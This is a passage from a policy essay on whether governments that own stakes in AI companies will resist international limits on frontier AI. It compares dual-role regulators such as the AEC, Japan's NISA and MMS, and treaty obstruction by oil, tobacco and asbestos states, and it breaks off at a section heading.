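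Slower growth could matter even more. If a limit left the US economy 1 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and federal revenue fell in proportion, the government would lose about $54 billion a year, over four times the one-off Intel loss. Nobody can confidently predict how a given limit would affect growth, but officials who believe AI will add several per cent to output will care far more about losing that growth than about a share price.

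The ratio also leaves out jobs, prestige and military value, which are harder to express in money. The Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies came to at most 0.015 per cent of federal revenue, but that share does not indicate how much the department relies on the companies.

These omissions matter more for some states than for others. The UAE taxes profits lightly and doesn't tax individuals' capital gains, so its holdings make up much of its direct financial interest in AI. The United States gets most of its return through taxes, and would have a strong reason to protect the industry even if it sold all its shares. If public ownership itself makes governments resist limits on frontier AI, the effect should be easiest to see in the Gulf and hardest to see in the United States.

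## Governments that promote and regulate the same technology

A government with little money in an industry may still regulate it leniently, because the same office often has to both promote the industry and keep it safe. Official inquiries into several disasters have blamed this double role, though some researchers think the inquiries exaggerated its importance. The disagreement matters for AI because several governments have given their AI offices both jobs.

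### How a double role weakens a regulator

It is hard for one office to weigh growth against safety, because the public can see a new power station open on a known date but can't see the accidents that a good safety rule prevents. An official who isn't sure whether a risk is real will find it easier to approve the project now and deal with the risk later.

Budgets and career incentives also favor promotion over regulation. Legislators who want the industry to grow ask the agency how much it has helped build, and ambitious staff learn that supporting projects helps their careers more than objecting to them. The agency can also move money from safety research to development.

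When a government promotes and regulates the same technology, bad news about safety reaches the promoters first. They can order more tests or keep a report internal before anyone outside knows there is a question. If the project breaks a rule, punishing it embarrasses the people who approved it. If the state owns the project, a fine only moves public money from one account to another.

### The US Atomic Energy Commission

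In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the AEC's overseers in Congress threatened to make it build reactors itself if private companies held back. One commissioner, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that nuclear power could be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

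In January 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) panel of outside experts reported privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the panel's report. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the utilities settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. One commissioner explained that waiting for the answers "might delay a very important program". Ten years later a blockage in the reactor's cooling system caused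 some of the fuel to melt, though very little radiation escaped.

The AEC also struggled to be open about the emergency cooling systems in ordinary reactors, which are meant to flood the core if it loses its normal cooling water. It had diverted money from safety research on these reactors to the fast breeder, despite complaints from its regulatory staff and the expert panel. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 then suggested that the emergency systems might fail, because about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak. The test core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor, so the results were far from conclusive. The AEC tried to keep them from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. At the time, its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder, and utilities were pressing for faster licences.

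On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency took over development. Critics had compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but Nixon had asked for a new agency partly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo.

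### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear safety agency, NISA, was part of the economy and industry ministry, METI, which promoted nuclear power. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, parliament set up an independent inquiry with the power to demand documents. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the utility that ran the plant.

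Since 2006 the regulators and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA told plant operators that they didn't need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for not doing so. The inquiry had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this. NISA also failed to pass on safety measures that the United States had introduced after the September 2001 attacks. The inquiry thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

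The inquiry said NISA's place inside METI made things worse, but it did not treat this as the whole explanation. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside METI, also went along with the delays. The inquiry concluded that a lack of expertise led to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it supervises. It warned that renaming institutions or replacing people would not be enough. Money from shareholdings can't explain NISA's behaviour, because the national government took control of TEPCO only in 2012, after the accident.

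### Oil revenue and the Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, both collected the government's income from offshore oil and regulated safety on the rigs. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports that Interior decided to split up MMS a month after the explosion.

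The presidential commission on the spill told the House Natural Resources Committee that it had traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said this had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports. Graham and the other co-chair, William Reilly, thought the reorganisation didn't go far enough, since the new divisions still answered to the same senior official.

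Graham also gave a simpler explanation, quoted in KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011), that Interior lacked the in-house expertise to enforce its own rules. According to the Arctic research group ARCUS, MMS's funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling. Splitting an agency does not address the lack of resources unless Congress also gives the new safety office more money.

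In *Structured to Fail?*, public policy professor Christopher Carrigan (2017) makes the most detailed case against blaming regulators' failures on their double roles, examining MMS, Japan's nuclear regulator and the US Federal Reserve. The layout of MMS gives his argument some support, because its revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, far from the many safety staff in offices around the Gulf. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post hosted by Middlebury College, adds that when MMS sped up drilling permits, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf expected. A separate safety agency would have had to deal with the same politicians.

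Carrigan concludes in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* that double roles cause the most trouble when the second mission conflicts with the targets of the agency's programmes. For AI, that would mean looking at whether an office has a growth target that a safety decision could make it miss, which matters more than whether promoters and regulators share a building or a minister.

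### The Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty from 1958 both to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, said soon afterwards that the airline was safe, but the FAA grounded it the following month.

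The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body that investigates accidents, blamed the airline, its maintenance contractor and the FAA. After a fire in 1988, the board had recommended smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems for that type of cargo hold, but the FAA had rejected them as too expensive for the benefit. An FAA responsible only for safety might also have weighed the costs, so the refusal isn't clear proof that its role in promoting aviation interfered with safety regulation.

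In October 1996, Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed its duty to regulate in a way that promoted the industry's development. Congress kept the FAA's duty to encourage civil aviation and did not move any offices out of the agency. The change does not seem to have been enough. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020, a House committee found that the FAA had left much of the safety approval work to Boeing employees, and that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request.

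### Violations and penalties at public facilities

Disasters are a poor sample because double-role agencies that work well don't prompt inquiries. Konisky and Teodoro avoided this problem by comparing thousands of ordinary facilities. For the US Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants (11 per cent government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18 per cent) from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities (89 per cent government-owned) from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for each facility's past violations, its state, the year, local income and poverty, and features such as size or water source.

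| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of health standards for water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report water quality | 29% more | Yes |
| Fine after breaking air rules | About 20% less likely | Yes |
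| Any sanction after breaking air rules | About 1% less likely | No |
| Formal action after breaking water rules | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. In a given year about 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were in serious breach, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference in breaches was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities were so varied.

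Their explanation is mostly political. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, but the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise prices or find the money. A regulator can threaten to close a private firm, but it can't close a town's only water supplier, and the public would end up paying any fine. Public bodies are also more likely to win an appeal. One example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that lost a court case over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

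Later studies of water utilities partly agree. Fu, Liu and Swallow's *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020) found more health violations at public systems but fewer failures to test and report, the opposite of Konisky and Teodoro's result on reporting. In all these comparisons, towns with private water companies may differ from other towns in ways that affect the water. Sorensen Montoya's *Privatization and Quality* (2024) tried to address this by following municipal systems in four states that were sold to private companies and comparing them with similar systems that stayed public. After a sale, violations fell by about 1.4 and an index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 per cent. Private systems also seemed to charge more, which fits the idea that private firms can pass on costs more easily.

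GAO's *Private Water Utilities*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that the federal database of water systems, which researchers use for this kind of comparison, contains inaccurate ownership information. Earnhart and Jacobson's finding that government-owned facilities react more strongly to enforcement also conflicts with the other findings.

This research is only indirect evidence about AI. Local governments owned most of the public facilities, while federal and state officials enforced the rules, so the regulator rarely owned what it was regulating. Intel is also about nine-tenths privately owned. Its private shareholders would lose money if it were fined, so it would probably respond to penalties much as a fully private company does.

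### Would separate agencies do better?

The NRC's record is mixed. Walker and Wellock, who wrote their history as NRC staff, say that development priorities overrode safety judgments less easily at the NRC than at the AEC. But four years after the NRC opened, half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together. Japan's experience since Fukushima is more encouraging. In 2012 Japan moved nuclear safety out of METI to a new authority attached to the environment ministry, and in 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart. But the disaster had turned much of the public against nuclear power, so a regulator inside METI might have become stricter too.

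Combining promotion and regulation in one agency has advantages. Carrigan and Poole (2015) note that it can blur the agency's goals and reduce its staff's motivation, but also helps the two sides share information and avoid duplicating work. Congressional staff advised against splitting the AEC in the 1950s because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. AI regulators would probably have the same problem, because AI laboratories pay far more than governments do. Government Executive's *Are Mixed Missions Always Evil?* (2010) suggests giving a mixed agency a strong internal critic instead of splitting it, as Congress did with the taxpayer advocate at the US tax authority. This seems worth doing, though the AEC's expert panel already played a similar role and the commissioners overrode it.

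Another reply is that a state can order a company it owns to change, while a private firm would go to court. The AEC's last years show how quickly a government body can change direction when its leaders want to. In 1971 a court ruled that the AEC was ignoring environmental law. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal, despite protests from utilities, and told the nuclear industry that the agency would no longer fight its battles.

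Ordering a company to close something is harder, even for a majority owner. François Hollande promised in 2012 to shut France's oldest nuclear plant, Fessenheim. The French state owned more than 80 per cent of EDF, which ran the plant, but the last reactor closed only in 2020, and the state agreed to compensate EDF. Because EDF also had private shareholders, the government couldn't treat the loss as purely its own. The US government, which has signed away most of its votes at Intel, would have much less control there.

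### AI bodies with two roles

None of the bodies in the table is exactly like the AEC, and some have no power to prohibit anything.

| Body | What it promotes or owns | What it tests or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Intel shares; exports of American AI | Chip exports; tests frontier models through CAISI |
| UK science and technology department | Public computing; a unit that can invest in AI companies | Tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute |
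| Japan's METI and its IT agency, IPA | Subsidies and shares for the chipmaker Rapidus | Exports of chipmaking equipment; IPA houses the AI Safety Institute |
| European Commission's DG CONNECT | AI gigafactories | General-purpose models, through the AI Office |
| China's internet regulator | A state fund that invests in AI | Security assessments of public AI services |

The US Commerce Department has the widest mix of roles. In June 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models for security risks, largely through voluntary agreements with developers, and is also supposed to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. This second role could matter more for international limits than the Intel shares do, because an office with some of the government's best evidence about dangerous models is also instructed to oppose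 regulation abroad.

The export licences are closer to the MMS case. Because the government takes a cut of Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China, each licence it refuses costs it money, just as each refused drilling permit cost MMS future royalties. The sums are small next to the federal budget, but so were MMS's royalties. Despite this financial interest, the administration restricted the release of leading models in June 2026.

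For now, CAISI's tests don't affect the value of anything Commerce owns, since Intel doesn't train frontier models. That would change if Lutnick got the sovereign wealth fund he prefers, put it in his own department and used it to hold shares in AI laboratories. CAISI would then be testing products that its parent department partly owned, and the head of the fund would see a bad result before the public did. Kalash's separate fund would avoid this, and so would moving CAISI to another department.

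Britain's AI Security Institute can't block a model's release, so the government's double role as promoter and regulator has less regulatory power to weaken. The conflict is more likely to arise over legislation. Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and the department that would write those rules also wants the same companies to build data centres in Britain.

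Japan has the closest overlap within a single agency. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) houses the AI Safety Institute and also holds the government's shares in Rapidus. The two are unlikely to clash soon, because the institute mostly writes guidance and evaluation methods and Rapidus makes chips. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology and sets no fines, but it puts overall policy under a headquarters led by the prime minister, which gives other ministries a way to object. However, IPA answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which lost its nuclear regulator after Fukushima because it also promoted nuclear power.

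## States that fought treaties to protect industries they owned

Saudi Arabia owns nearly all of the oil company Saudi Aramco and has spent more than thirty years slowing the UN climate talks. Its record is the obvious precedent for the concern that states with money in AI will fight limits on it. But Norway owns two-thirds of its main oil company and supports a move away from fossil fuels, while the United States has obstructed climate treaties without owning an oil company. Applying these cases to AI requires separating the effect of owning an industry from the effect of needing its revenue.

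### How Saudi Arabia slows the climate talks

Depledge (2008), in *Striving for No*, used Saudi Arabia to examine the less familiar case of a delegation that joins negotiations to prevent an agreement. Most negotiators want some kind of agreement, even if they disagree about its terms.

Saudi Arabia's biggest success in the climate talks came before governments had agreed on any targets. When they were writing the rules for the climate convention in the early 1990s, Saudi Arabia and its allies in OPEC, the oil exporters' group, refused to follow the normal UN practice of letting a large majority, such as two-thirds, take decisions. Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts (2023), in *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism*, explain that governments never resolved this dispute. Almost every important decision therefore needs consensus, and two or three determined countries can stop it.

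Saudi delegates also use up time by objecting to meetings that run late and questioning whether a document counts as a negotiating text. At the 2021 conference in Glasgow, they argued that nobody could discuss the main political agreement because it wasn't on the agenda. Morten Flisnes, a researcher whose work Depledge and colleagues cite, counted 45 acts of obstruction in open meetings between 2012 and 2018. The true number is probably higher, since much of the bargaining happens in closed meetings.

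In the 1990s Saudi Arabia wanted compensation for the oil sales it would lose to climate policy. It later asked for help diversifying its economy, and it now promotes carbon capture, which would let countries keep burning oil. Climate negotiators discuss such losses under the heading "response measures", which Saudi persistence has made the fourth most discussed substantive subject on the agenda. Saudi negotiators have also tied this subject to aid for poorer countries that face floods and rising seas. Donors don't want to compensate oil exporters, so the link has delayed that aid.

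Saudi Arabia also contests the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research, and governments approve its summaries line by line. In 1995 Saudi Arabia, with support from US lobbyists, tried and failed to keep out a sentence saying humans were already affecting the climate. A year later, 11 countries, mostly OPEC members, objected to using the report as a basis for urgent action. More than 100 countries were in favour, but the passage was still removed. In the panel's latest assessment, completed in 2023, Saudi Arabia intervened 390 times across four summaries, one of which lost every reference to fossil fuel emissions.

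The energy ministry, which works closely with Aramco, has always dominated the Saudi delegation. Because the same ministry looks after the company and does the negotiating, it doesn't have to overrule an environmental regulator.

Depledge and colleagues put oil and gas at half of Saudi GDP and 70 per cent of export income, which gave the kingdom a clear reason to fear a treaty. A leaked US cable, quoted in Climate Action Network's *Saudi Arabia, Wikileaks and Climate Diplomacy* (2010), is more direct evidence of that fear. In the American ambassador's view, Saudi officials expected a treaty to cut their income just as they had to pay for diversifying the economy. The ambassador added that the king didn't want Saudi Arabia singled out as the bad actor. Depledge and colleagues, by contrast, describe the country as unconcerned about its reputation in the talks. If the ambassador was right, public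 criticism might have had more effect than they suggest.

### From Belém to Antalya, and the plastics talks

At the COP30 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels. They included the exporters Norway and Australia, according to *This year’s climate talks saw real progress*. The final text didn't mention the roadmap. An observer quoted in Semafor's *COP30 falls short of ambitious deal on fossil fuels* blamed "implacable opposition" from Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Russia and India. During the conference, Osama Faqeeha, the Saudi deputy environment minister, argued that "the issue is the emissions, it's not the fuel", according to e-mc2.gr's *‘Empty Deal’ at COP30 as Petrostates Block Progress on Fossil Fuel Phaseout*.

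It is unclear how many countries opposed a fossil fuel roadmap at COP30. Carbon Brief's *Leak casts doubt on COP30's informal list of fossil fuel roadmap opponents* found that the Brazilian hosts had compiled a list of 84 after a meeting with about 50 countries, adding members of negotiating alliances. One of these alliances was the 22-member Arab Group, which Saudi Arabia chaired. Some countries in the alliances disagreed with their group, so a chair's refusal can look like the refusal of many states.

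A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the other side used the veto. According to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026), Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, said Saudi Arabia had insisted that "these words must be out", referring to the fossil fuel wording. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final draft, which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. OPEC's secretary general said afterwards that oil producers had been willing to accept the text. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) blames the EU for the collapse and lists groups totalling more than 100 developing countries that did not support the roadmap.

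Consensus therefore helps other states too, but it suits oil exporters better, because a state that wants to keep selling oil loses little when talks fail, while a low-lying island loses a great deal. Papua New Guinea and Mexico's proposal to change the convention in a way that would have opened the way to voting had already stalled on the first day in Antalya.

Oil and gas are the main raw materials for plastic, and talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025 after oil producers objected, according to Premium Beauty News' *Plastic pollution* (2026). About 100 countries want the treaty to address growth in plastic production. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit and prefer to focus on waste. The chair's latest paper includes one option that would exclude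 production from the treaty and another that would let countries take any measures they think national security requires. Negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

In the plastics treaty talks, Saudi Arabia, which has a giant state oil company, wants the same thing as a government that has none. That alone is reason to be cautious about attributing the Saudi position to ownership.

### Japan Tobacco and the tobacco convention

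The Japanese state was a shareholder in Japan Tobacco, the world's third-largest multinational cigarette company, while governments negotiated the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in six sessions between October 2000 and February 2003. Japanese law required the state to own 67 per cent of the company until March 2002. Its share was 50 per cent by the time *Health treaty dilution* (Assunta and Chapman, 2006) examined Japan's part in the talks.

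The finance ministry, which had great influence over the company, sent nobody to the first two sessions. By the sixth it had as many delegates as the health ministry, and Japan's delegation had grown from 7 people to 20, the largest of any country. Assunta and Chapman compared the company's public statement with the government's proposals and the final treaty:

| Subject | First draft | Japan Tobacco | Japanese government | Final treaty |
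|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "light" and "mild" | Ban | No ban | "Appropriate measures" so that they don't mislead | No misleading labels, which may include these words |
| Picture warnings | Required | No position listed | Optional | Optional |
| Advertising | Strict restrictions | No total ban | "Appropriate" restrictions | A comprehensive ban, or restrictions |
| Legal liability | Countries must legislate | No position listed | Delete | Countries must consider legislating |

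The positions are close, and Japan got much of what it asked for, though the liability clause survived in a weaker form and the advertising clause arguably became stronger than in the first draft. Assunta and Chapman also counted at least 34 uses of "appropriate" in Japan's proposals and 62 in the treaty. This is weak evidence, because diplomats put that word into most treaties. Assunta chaired an alliance of groups that campaigned for the convention, so she wasn't a neutral observer, but the proposals are on record.

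Governments can also oppose tobacco controls for reasons other than ownership. The United States and Germany opposed a total ban on tobacco advertising, according to Global Health Watch, and neither government had such a shareholding. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, used internal industry documents to trace the tobacco companies' campaign to influence the convention. Derek Yach, who had run the WHO's tobacco programme, told Assunta that Japan resists any rule that forces businesses to change, including rules on food and medicines.

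Japan's finance ministry would have had a reason to resist even without owning any shares, because it also collected tobacco tax. A 1984 law gives Japanese tobacco policy the aims of growing the industry and securing stable government revenue, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*. *Survey Methods of the 2018 International Tobacco Control (ITC) Japan Survey* reports that tax made up 63 per cent of the retail price of cigarettes around 2018. Even if the remaining 37 per cent had all been Japan Tobacco's profit, a half-owner's share would have been 18.5 per cent of the price. The ministry therefore had much more to lose on domestic sales as a tax collector than as a shareholder.

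Japan Tobacco's foreign sales are a better test of whether ownership matters, because Japan collects no tobacco tax on them. Global Tobacco Index's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) reports that Japanese ambassadors promoted the company's business in Bangladesh, Egypt and Indonesia. Ownership would explain this, though embassies promote private companies too. If resistance depended on the size of the state's stake, it should have eased when the legal minimum fell in 2002, yet Japan's delegation grew at each of the last two sessions.

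Japan ratified the convention in June 2004, among the first 20 countries to do so. A senior official wrote that ratification required no new laws or spending. A state that owns part of an industry may therefore negotiate willingly and sign early, once it has weakened the text enough that complying requires little change. The number of investor states that join AI talks or sign declarations would be a poor measure of their willingness to accept limits.

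### Canada and chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of a listed chemical to tell importing countries about the hazard and respect their decision on whether to accept it, but it doesn't ban the chemical. Adding a chemical to the list requires consensus, and for years Canada was among the countries that kept chrysotile off it. Canada mined asbestos almost entirely for export while contractors were removing it from the country's own parliament buildings.

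The order of events in 2011 and 2012 is as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2011 | Canada speaks against listing chrysotile at the convention's meeting in Geneva |
| Late 2011 | Canada's last two asbestos mines stop production |
| June 2012 | Quebec's Liberal government approves a C$58 million loan to reopen one of them, the Jeffrey mine |
| 4 September 2012 | The Parti Québécois, which has promised to cancel the loan, wins the provincial election |
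| 14 September 2012 | The federal industry minister, Christian Paradis, announces that Canada will stop opposing the listing |
| 19 September 2012 | The new Quebec government takes office |

Canada opposed the listing years before the loan, so the loan can't explain that opposition, though it may help explain when Canada dropped it. Paradis blamed Quebec's incoming government, saying it made no sense for Canada to defend a product that the only province producing it intended to stop mining. But the federal government changed course before anyone formally cancelled the loan, and after the mines had been idle for months. Doctors and cancer charities had also been pressing Ottawa for years. The simplest reading is that Canada gave up its position when it had almost no industry left to protect.

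The Canadian federal government had no shares in the mines. Quebec had owned some through a state company but sold them in the early 1990s, before governments wrote the convention. Local politics still tied the federal government to the industry, because Paradis represented the district around Thetford Mines, a town that grew around asbestos mining. The federal government had also long helped to fund the industry's lobby group. Canada therefore fought a treaty for an industry it sponsored but did not own, which makes it a closer precedent for Stargate than for the U.S. government's Intel shares.

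It also shows that a small amount of money can be enough to make a government fight a treaty. A C$58 million loan is trivial for Canada, and even for Quebec. Blocking the listing caused Canada some embarrassment abroad, but the people who would have benefited from warnings mostly lived in India and other importing countries and couldn't vote in Quebec.

After Canada withdrew its objection, Russia, Kazakhstan and several other countries blocked the listing at the next meeting, in 2013. Where decisions require consensus, persuading one state to sell or abandon its stake will not secure agreement if another is ready to object.

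### Norway, Denmark and the United States

Ownership does not always make states hostile to climate agreements. Norway's government owns 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor and holds direct shares in oil and gas fields through a second company, Petoro. Yet unlike Saudi Arabia, it backed the roadmap in Belém, and in Antalya it joined the EU and Britain in objecting to the draft without fossil fuel wording, according to Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #6*.

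Norway can probably do this because its petroleum revenue goes into a wealth fund, and the government aims to spend only about the fund's expected yearly return, around 3 per cent. A fall in oil income therefore affects Norway's budget slowly, whereas in Saudi Arabia, where oil pays for more than half of the budget, the effect comes the same year.

Norway's support has required little of it so far, however. The roadmap was voluntary, and Norway still issues new drilling licences. De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, list it with Saudi Arabia, the United States and Japan among the countries that tried to make carbon capture a normal part of IPCC assessments. No treaty has yet required Norway to produce less oil, so nobody knows whether it would agree to one that did.

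Denmark did limit its own oil and gas production. In December 2020 its parliament cancelled a licensing round, banned new ones and set 2050 as the end date for extraction. The state had a 20 per cent share in the main North Sea fields through a public fund, and the government put the cost at about 13 billion kroner, roughly $2 billion. The sacrifice was modest because output had been falling for years, companies had shown little interest in the cancelled round, and existing fields may keep producing. Denmark also owns just over half of Ørsted, a former state oil and gas company that now builds wind farms. This holding, one of the state's largest, gains from climate policy, so ownership doesn't always push a state towards the older industry.

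The United States owns no national oil company. It signed but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries, and later withdrew from the Paris Agreement. De Pryck and colleagues attribute the Kyoto decision mainly to conflict within the executive branch and Congress, where fossil fuel companies lobbied hard. In 2018 the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Private companies with enough political influence can evidently get a government to oppose climate agreements for them, as Saudi Arabia does for Aramco.

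### Ownership or dependence on the revenue

| State | What the government owned | How much it depended on the revenue | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Nearly all of Aramco | Very heavily | Obstructed climate talks for three decades |
| Norway | 67% of Equinor, shares in fields | Heavily, but cushioned by its fund | Backed fossil fuel wording, kept drilling |
| Denmark | 20% of the main fields | Lightly | Ended new licences |
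| Japan | Half to two-thirds of Japan Tobacco | Moderately, mostly through tax | Weakened the text, then ratified it |
| Canada | No mines; Quebec offered a loan | Hardly at all | Blocked the listing until mining had stopped |
| United States | No oil company | Lightly | Rejected Kyoto, opposes limits on plastic production |

Dependence on an industry's revenue explains Saudi, Norwegian and Danish opposition to treaties better than state ownership does. Neither explains opposition from Canada or the United States, where the pressure came from companies, workers and the politicians who represented them.

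Research on many countries doesn't settle whether owning an industry itself makes states resist treaties. De Pryck and colleagues review why states obstruct climate talks. Their explanations include historical emissions, reliance on exporting or importing fossil fuels, leaders' beliefs, and the influence of domestic interest groups, but not state ownership of the companies. There seem to be no studies of treaty talks that separate the effect of ownership from that of revenue across many states, perhaps because the two so often go together.

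The "Fossil of the Day" awards, which campaigners give to countries they accuse of holding up the climate talks, offer a rough test of whether states that own oil companies obstruct more. De Pryck and colleagues list the winners on nine occasions from 2015 to 2023. The United States and Australia, which have no national oil company, appear seven times each, Norway five times and Saudi Arabia four. Campaigners choose countries they think they can embarrass, which must lower the Saudi score, so the list can't show that ownership makes states more cooperative. But it does make it hard to argue that obstruction comes mainly from owners.

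State ownership may affect how a government resists a treaty more than whether it resists. In Saudi Arabia and Japan, the ministry closest to the company joined the delegation. The American oil industry had to persuade Congress and the White House, and it lost some influence when the president changed. According to De Pryck and colleagues, US obstruction receded under Barack Obama, and the country rejoined the Paris Agreement under Joe Biden. Saudi policy has barely changed since the early 1990s. Differences between democracies and monarchies could explain much of this contrast, but a permanent seat for the owner's ministry probably contributes.

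### How far the comparison carries to AI

Government stakes in AI are newer than those in oil and mostly much smaller, even in the UAE. A finished data centre also employs few people, so AI has no equivalent of the mining towns that made asbestos hard to abandon. But the Canadian government opposed a treaty in defence of an industry that hardly mattered to its budget, so a small stake relative to the budget does not guarantee cooperation.

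The harm from AI might also fall more directly on the state that owns it. Burning Saudi oil warms the whole planet, and Canada's asbestos mostly made people ill in other countries. A badly controlled model could do its first damage inside the agencies and companies of the state that financed it, so that state would have a selfish reason to want limits. The older cases suggest that this reason is weaker than it sounds. Saudi Arabia is getting hotter and its groundwater is falling, but Depledge and colleagues see little sign of a new strategy. Smoking harms Japan's own citizens, and an estimated 200,000 people a year die there from tobacco-related diseases, according to the Global Tobacco Index. But those deaths come slowly, and none can be traced to a clause in a treaty. A sudden AI accident would be much easier to connect to a decision, at least afterward. Japan changed its nuclear regulation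 within two years of the Fukushima accident.

The biggest difference is the number of states negotiating. Saudi Arabia's methods depend on a conference of nearly 200 countries with a crowded agenda and a consensus rule. Limits on frontier AI would probably begin with the United States, China and perhaps a few others, because they have most of the chips. The UAE couldn't block such an agreement by disputing the agenda. Willing countries can cut their own emissions without a reluctant oil exporter, but they couldn't leave the United States or China out of an agreement on frontier AI, so each of the two would have a veto that no voting rule could remove.

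If the talks moved to a wider body, its decision-making rules would matter as much as they did for climate. Depledge and colleagues mention a proposal to let seven-eighths of the countries decide, which would stop a handful of investor states from blocking everyone else. Governments would find that easier to agree on early, before they knew which limits they wanted to block. A national security exemption like the one proposed in the plastics talks would be harder to keep out, because armies now use these models so much.

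The tobacco convention also has a rule that AI negotiators could copy. In 2008 governments wrote guidelines on keeping the tobacco industry out of health policy. Japan intended to weaken them for state-owned companies, according to Citizen News' *Japan among 160 countries meeting to limit big tobacco's influence* (2008), a campaigner's account from the meeting. Under the guidelines, governments should nonetheless treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other. A similar rule for AI would keep the managers of a government's AI holdings out of its delegation. Such a rule has limits, since Japan's finance ministry still holds a third of Japan Tobacco and oversees the tobacco law.

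## How the United States treated AI limits as its stakes grew

Saudi Arabia and Japan already owned their companies when treaty talks began, so we can't know how they would have negotiated otherwise. The United States is a better comparison because it acquired its AI shares and rewrote its AI rules within the same two years.

Washington was lenient before it owned any shares. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to give the government their safety tests (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In May 2025 the administration said it would drop another Biden rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Commerce Department got its Intel shares that August, so they cannot explain either decision. If the shares mattered, the government should have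 become more reluctant to impose limits afterwards. It loosened chip export controls over the next few months, but then restricted two companies' models in June 2026 and tightened chip export controls in November.

### A percentage of chip sales to China

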